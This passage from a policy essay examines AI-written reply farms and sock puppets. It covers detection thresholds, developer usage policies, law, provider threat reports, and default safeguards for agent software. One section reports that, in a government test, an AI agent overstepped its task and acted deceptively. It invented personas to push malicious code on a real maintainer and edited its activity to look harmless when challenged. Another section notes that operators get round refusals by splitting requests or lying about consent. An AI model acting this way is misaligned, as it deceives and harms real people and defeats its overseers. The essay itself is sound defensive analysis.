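3. Software combines evidence about each account, such as posting times, shared contact details, and text or watermark scores pooled over many replies. A moderately suspicious account's replies rank lower. A highly suspicious account gets a check before it can reply to more strangers.
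4. The user chooses between a device check, a selfie video, a credential from one of several issuers, and review by a person for anyone who can't use the others. Someone who declines can still read, answer people they know and close the account.
5. The platform suspends an account only on separate evidence of abuse, such as a fake support address that 50 accounts share. Passing a check doesn't protect an account that later behaves like a farm.

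Using a check as an intermediate step greatly reduces the harm from false positives. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, including one million undeclared bots. Its detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 800,000 bots and 990,000 people. Assume also that operators hire people to get 10% of the flagged bots through the check. The last row uses a stricter threshold, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.05%.

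| What the platform does | Bots stopped | People wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends every flagged account | 800,000 | 990,000 |
| Checks every flagged account, and 2% of people don't pass | 720,000 | 19,800 |
| Checks every flagged account, and 10% of people don't pass | 720,000 | 99,000 |
| Checks only the accounts above the stricter threshold, and 2% of people don't pass | 450,000 | 990 |

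The stricter threshold is the better place to start. It lets 500,000 bots escape the check, but the limit on new accounts would hold them to at most 10 million replies a day to strangers, and fewer if the platform ranks some of those replies lower. Without that limit, if each bot sent 1,000 replies a day, the total would be 500 million.

The platform can set the threshold by deciding how many real people it is prepared to stop by mistake. If F is the detector's false positive rate and r is the share of flagged people who fail or refuse the check, then

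share of real people wrongly stopped = F × r

To wrongly block no more than 1 in 100,000 people per round of checks, a platform where 2% of people don't pass the check needs a detector with a false positive rate of at most 0.05%. If 10% don't pass, the limit is 0.01%. These limits are hard for a detector to meet. They also apply to each round, so a platform that repeats the checks every month will block more people over a year.

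The platform can't use its overall failure rate as r, because the failures include bots. It could estimate r by sending the check to a random sample of long-standing accounts that very likely belong to people and counting how many don't finish. The sample should include people with old phones, people who use only a browser, and people who, like Spiegel, don't want the app.

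## What developers of language model agents should refuse and build in

A platform can act against a reply farm only once the farm's accounts exist. The company that supplies the language model may see the farm earlier, when the operator asks for personas, replies or code to post them, and can refuse to help. Developers of the surrounding agent software can make farming harder by default.

### What the developers forbid

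Anthropic has the most specific rules. Its *Usage Policy* bans fake personas and accounts that mislead people about who is behind a message, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. Examples include sock puppets, fake reviews and astroturfing. The ban also covers building or selling tools for such campaigns, so someone who rents out sock puppet software violates it even without running any accounts. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document, dates the current version to November 12, 2026.

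OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are much shorter. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" as well as political campaigning and lobbying, but do not mention fake accounts or astroturfing. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Fifty invented residents arguing about a parking charge might not meet that definition, but they would surely count as deceit.

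OpenAI used to be much stricter. According to the policy's change log, the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not allow tweet generators, and until October 2022 developers needed its approval before launching an app. It now monitors customers after launch instead. The old policy would have stopped most reply tools, including honest ones.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, formerly called xAI, bans creating fake accounts and "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". Read literally, the transparency rule would forbid people to post an unlabeled reply suggested by the Grok button in X's own post box, which the company almost certainly doesn't intend.

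| Developer | Fake accounts | Hiding the use of AI | Spam | Artificial engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned by name | Bots may not claim to be human, and public-facing agents must disclose that they are AI | Banned | Banned by name for agents |
| OpenAI | Not named, but "deceit" probably covers them | Banned for ChatGPT agent | Banned | Not named |
| SpaceXSI | Banned by name | Banned | Banned | Not named, but false endorsements are banned |
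| Google | Not named, but deceptive impersonation is banned | Banned if someone claims human authorship in order to deceive | Banned | Not named |
| Meta (Llama 3 and 4) | Impersonation is banned | Banned if someone presents output as human-written | Banned | Banned by name |

(The entries for OpenAI's agent, Google and Meta come from OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's use policy for Llama 3, and the Llama 4 license reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB.)

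Many of these clauses do not cover commercial engagement farming. Suppose a consultant uses software to post 300 friendly replies a day under strangers' posts, from an account in the consultant's own name. The consultant impersonates nobody, sells nothing in the replies and supports no candidate. The spam clause fits best, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all leave "spam" undefined.

Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents for "artificial engagement (e.g., through likes or comments)" on social media. The main policy also forbids circumventing other platforms' terms. The consultant's software would do this by breaking X's rule against unsolicited automated replies. Meta's ban on "false online engagement" might apply too, but anyone can run a Llama model on their own computer, where Meta cannot see what it writes.

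A written ban's effect also depends on enforcement, which developers used to say little about. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that in 2023 ten out of ten leading developers surveyed published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they took action.

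### What the law requires

Some legal duties apply whatever a provider's terms allow. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that sells an automated reply tool under its own name is probably a provider under the Act, even if another company supplies the language model.

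The article gives the tool's customers a narrower duty. They must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An automated account that comments on a housing development may need a disclosure, but one that writes "Great insight!" under strangers' posts probably doesn't.

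California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person, so AI-assisted replies seem to fall outside it. Most engagement farming also seems to fall outside it, because bland compliments aren't used to sell anything or influence a vote.

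The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, including testimonials written by AI. A machine-written reply from an invented satisfied customer is therefore illegal even if the product is excellent. If a real customer has a tie to the seller, such as payment or free products, the commission's separate Endorsement Guides call for the customer to disclose it.

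The same rule bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or comments from bots, if they misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. This would cover a farm that sells comments. But when the consultant's automated replies attract real followers, the consultant can offer those followers to sponsors without breaking this part of the rule, so the law has much the same gap as the developers' policies.

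### What providers have caught

The case closest to a commercial reply farm comes from Anthropic's report of March 2025. Someone was selling "influence as a service", using more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook to promote clients' political views. AI News' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* reports that the operator used Claude to make tactical decisions about the accounts as well as to write. The clients' views variously supported or opposed European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, and the motive was presumably money.

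Anthropic reported that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic users, an average of a few hundred or more per persona. The figure doesn't show how many of those users replied or whether any changed their minds. None of the accounts' posts went viral. The operator apparently preferred to promote moderate views over a long period.

OpenAI has published more cases, and in several of them replies were a minor part of the operation. One Russian operation mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting articles on a website called IBI. It also used ChatGPT to write replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, on a range of topics. OpenAI found that these replies typically ended by asking the person to follow the IBI channel. This is ordinary engagement farming for a political campaign, and the individual replies would have been hard to tell from a small newsletter's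 attempts to find readers.

One of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) is an operation that mainly spammed comments and apparently came from the Philippines.

A year later, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote criticism of American data centers while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for output in both Chinese and English. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it extract usernames from text and format them for worksheets.

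X announced two months later that it had found Chinese bots complaining about the same subject. The overlap doesn't prove that one operator ran both networks, but if one did, OpenAI's ban did not end the campaign.

These reports give little reason to think that better writing brings a campaign more readers. In another Chinese operation, which criticized American technology and tariffs, OpenAI found activity on only one platform and no sign of further spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covers cases up to February, reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting account explains most of the difference. Its example is an operation linked to the Russian media network Rybar. According to Glavnoe.in.ua's *OpenAI banned a set of accounts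 that generated Russian propaganda content*, Rybar posted through both its own branded accounts and profiles that disclosed no connection to it.

Threat reports are a poor guide to how common reply farms are, because providers can describe only the operators they catch, and some of those are careless. For example, the operators in the June 2026 report had asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions. Threat reports also focus on foreign influence and crime, so a consultant who posts 300 bland replies a day is much less likely to appear in one, even if thousands of consultants do the same.

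### Why refusal alone is weak

A model can refuse a request that plainly describes a fake crowd, but models have not always done so. In 2024, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute sent 2,200 requests for election disinformation to 13 language models and found that most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. Those models are old and current ones may well behave differently, but there is still a trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

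Even a high refusal rate costs a farm little if the operator can simply try again. If a model refuses a share r of requests, and each attempt is independent, the average number of attempts per usable reply is

attempts = 1 / (1 − r)

If a model refuses 90% of requests, the operator needs an average of ten attempts to get one reply, which has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the model's price. In the earlier profit example, such a rise hardly reduced the farm's profit, and the model would have to refuse 99% of requests to eliminate it. Refusals may be more useful as evidence, since a provider can easily notice a customer whose requests are refused nine times out of ten.

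The operator rarely needs to make a suspicious request. "Write a friendly two-sentence reply to this post from a hockey fan" is harmless when a hockey fan asks for it. An operator with fifty personas can send the same request in fifty separate conversations, each with no evidence of the other forty-nine. If the model refused all such requests, it would mostly refuse people who want help with one reply.

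Operators can also lie, as the Zurich researchers did about consent, and a model has no means of checking. A model that accepts every claim of permission is therefore easy to fool, but rejecting all such claims would make it useless to honest researchers and businesses.

Operators can also use models from more than one company. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that they increasingly use several models. For example, a likely Russian operation that had returned after a ban used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Each provider then sees only part of the work, and no provider monitors an operator who runs an open-weight model.

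### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

Most of these problems involve an operator who wants to deceive, but in July 2026, AI agents began deceiving people on their own during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had given them a cybersecurity puzzle inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

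AISI ran the puzzle 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one connected effort, so Mythos 5's rate of about one in five is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this elsewhere.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the puzzle nearly impossible to solve honestly. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because AISI saw some of it in runs with correct instructions.

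The model may have believed that the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned this way, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the episode as evidence about the model's alignment and not only as a fault in the test. Newer Claude models began the same attack far less often in replays, according to Constantin.

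This resembled a small reply farm, with several invented people agreeing in a comment thread to influence a single reader. A company that tells an agent to "get our launch noticed" and gives it unrestricted internet access could conceivably end up with sock puppets it never requested, and might not find out until a platform suspended them. Developers therefore need to limit what an agent can do as well as what its operator can ask for.

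### A line based on deployment

The same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on who posts it and how, so developers should base their decisions mainly on how the customer will use the text. Four features of a deployment matter most.

- **Many personas.** One operator speaks through several accounts that appear to be independent people.
- **Hidden automation.** Software posts without a person's approval, and readers cannot see this.
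- **Unsolicited targets.** The replies go to people who have not mentioned the account or otherwise invited an answer.
- **Invented experience.** The text claims a life, job, illness or purchase that the person behind the account never had.

A request to write replies under many personas, or to invent personal experience, is reason enough to refuse if the replies are meant for real, unsuspecting readers. Using many personas gives readers false evidence of how many people hold a view, and invented experience gives them false evidence of what someone has lived through.

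Developers can usually fix a reply bot that is only undisclosed or only uninvited by changing the deployment. An operator can label an undisclosed bot, and uninvited replies can be welcome, as WikiTextBot's summaries on Reddit perhaps were. But an agent should not post automated replies that are both undisclosed and uninvited, whoever owns the account, because they let one person take up thousands of strangers' time while each of them thinks somebody has read their post.

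The table applies this line to six requests.

| Request | Features present | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Make my reply to this post clearer." | None | Help |
| "Translate everything I write on this forum into English." | None | Help, however many replies there are |
| "Answer people who mention our company, from a labeled account." | None | Build it, with a way to reach a person |
| "Find posts about accounting and reply to them all day from my account." | Hidden automation, unsolicited targets | Find the posts and draft replies, but leave the customer to approve each one |
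| "Write replies from happy customers who recommend our app." | Invented experience, usually many personas | Refuse, and offer to help the company contact real customers |
| "Run fifty local residents who oppose the new housing." | All four | Refuse the replies, the biographies and the posting code |

The accounting request is the hardest because it comes from a real person with a real business and resembles what reply tools openly sell. If the agent only drafts replies, the request keeps most of its legitimate value, since the accountant can still find people with questions and answer them quickly. Drafting also limits the volume. If the accountant takes ten seconds to review each draft, 50 replies take about eight minutes and 1,000 take nearly three hours.

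An agent should refuse the request for fifty residents even if the operator splits it into parts, provided the agent can see the parts. An agent that holds the passwords to fifty accounts has much more information than a chatbot asked for one sentence, and it should use that information. The provider has even more, because all of a customer's requests go through the same API account. It can easily recognize a customer who sends strangers' posts all day, asks for replies in fifty voices and tells the model never to admit to being AI, although no single request would be enough. Looking for such patterns means monitoring customers, so a provider should start with request volumes and repeated instructions, and read individual conversations only when these look suspicious.

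### The case against strict refusal

Critics of strict rules can point out that machine-written replies help many people. They let people who write poorly in English join English discussions, and people who cannot type keep up with a conversation. A blanket ban would silence these people, while reply farms would switch to open-weight models.

This is a strong argument against banning machine-written text but a weak argument against a rule based on deployment, because translation and dictation involve none of the four features. It does show that developers should define approval carefully, as a person's choice to send that particular reply. Nikita Bier of X suggested that a human should be "tapping on the screen", but people who control a computer by voice or eye movement do not tap a screen to send a reply.

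Customer service agents can also continue to operate, because a company has no good reason to hide that its support account is automated. Anthropic's policy already requires agents that deal directly with the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of a chat or in the product's interface. Reply sections have no equivalent to the start of a chat, and many readers see only one reply, so the AI label there should appear beside the account's name.

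Developers should give satire more latitude, so that a parody account can invent a whole life for its character as long as it discloses that it is parody. Anthropic's ban on fake personas exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Disclosure can spoil a joke that depends on fooling people for a moment, but without that requirement anyone could claim the exemption by calling a sock puppet a joke. The loss is small, since readers can still enjoy a good parody account after its biography tells them it is one.

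Research is the hardest exception. Much of what is known about reply farms comes from scientists who deceived someone, for example by posting false pleas for help to attract scammers. A bait account invites replies instead of sending them to strangers, so it does much less harm than the false identities in the Zurich experiment. Researchers who want to test persuasion can often recruit participants to a private network, as Alister and colleagues did with Magpie Social. They can tell participants in advance that some accounts may be artificial without saying which.

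For the remaining cases, the provider should check the permission itself instead of leaving the model to judge a claim in the prompt. OpenAI already grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its policies, and Google may make exceptions for scientific or artistic reasons. A provider could ask for the ethics committee's decision and the platform's consent, then open the restricted functions to that project only. This would be slow and would probably exclude some good researchers without university backing.

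### Defaults in agent software

AISI concluded from its incident that good containment should not depend on whether a model respects its boundaries. It is tightening the network controls in its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. The same principle suits reply agents, because an instruction such as "do not spam" works only if the model follows it, while the program that publishes the replies can enforce a limit whatever the model writes.

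A developer could build in the following defaults:

1. **Human approval.** The agent saves replies to strangers as drafts, and the program posts only those that a person has approved one at a time. A labeled agent may answer people who mention it without approval.
2. **Disclosure.** The program checks that an automated account carries the platform's label and names its operator before it starts posting. The agent never denies being AI and never claims a human experience. If a person wants to mention their own experience in a draft, they supply it themselves.
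3. **Rate limits.** The program counts replies to strangers across all of an operator's accounts.
4. **Operator identity.** The vendor records which customer controls which accounts and signs the agent's requests, so a platform can trace a complaint to a responsible party.
5. **No new accounts.** The agent can use only accounts that its operator has connected, and it cannot open others or get around a platform's sign-up checks.

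The rule against claiming human experience matters even when the operator is honest. Nobody seems to have wanted Meta's Facebook bot to claim that it had a child in a New York school. A model trained on millions of parents' posts can easily write like a parent, so the developer has to deliberately prevent it from claiming to be one.

The rate limit is much stronger if it applies to each operator rather than each account. The farm in the profit example sent 1,000 replies a day and made about $600 a month. It could get around a limit of 20 replies a day per account by spreading its replies over 50 accounts. If the same limit applied to the operator, the farm would make about $12 a month, before paying $8 for a Premium subscription. An agency that manages accounts for many real clients would need a higher limit, which the vendor could grant after checking who the clients are.

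People can approve replies without reading them, so the program should not offer a button that approves a whole batch. Someone who clicks "approve" once a second can still send 1,000 replies in 17 minutes, so the program could also show the original post above each draft and pause when approvals come faster than anyone could read. A farm could pay people to click slowly, but it would then have to pay wages that language models had let it avoid.

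Operators who can program can remove these defaults from open-source software or write a posting program without them. The defaults would mainly affect people who buy finished products, such as the founders and consultants who now buy reply tools. Most of these customers want attention for something real and have their own reputations to protect. Many would probably accept a tool that drafts 20 good replies a day, especially if their competitors could not easily buy one that sends 1,000.
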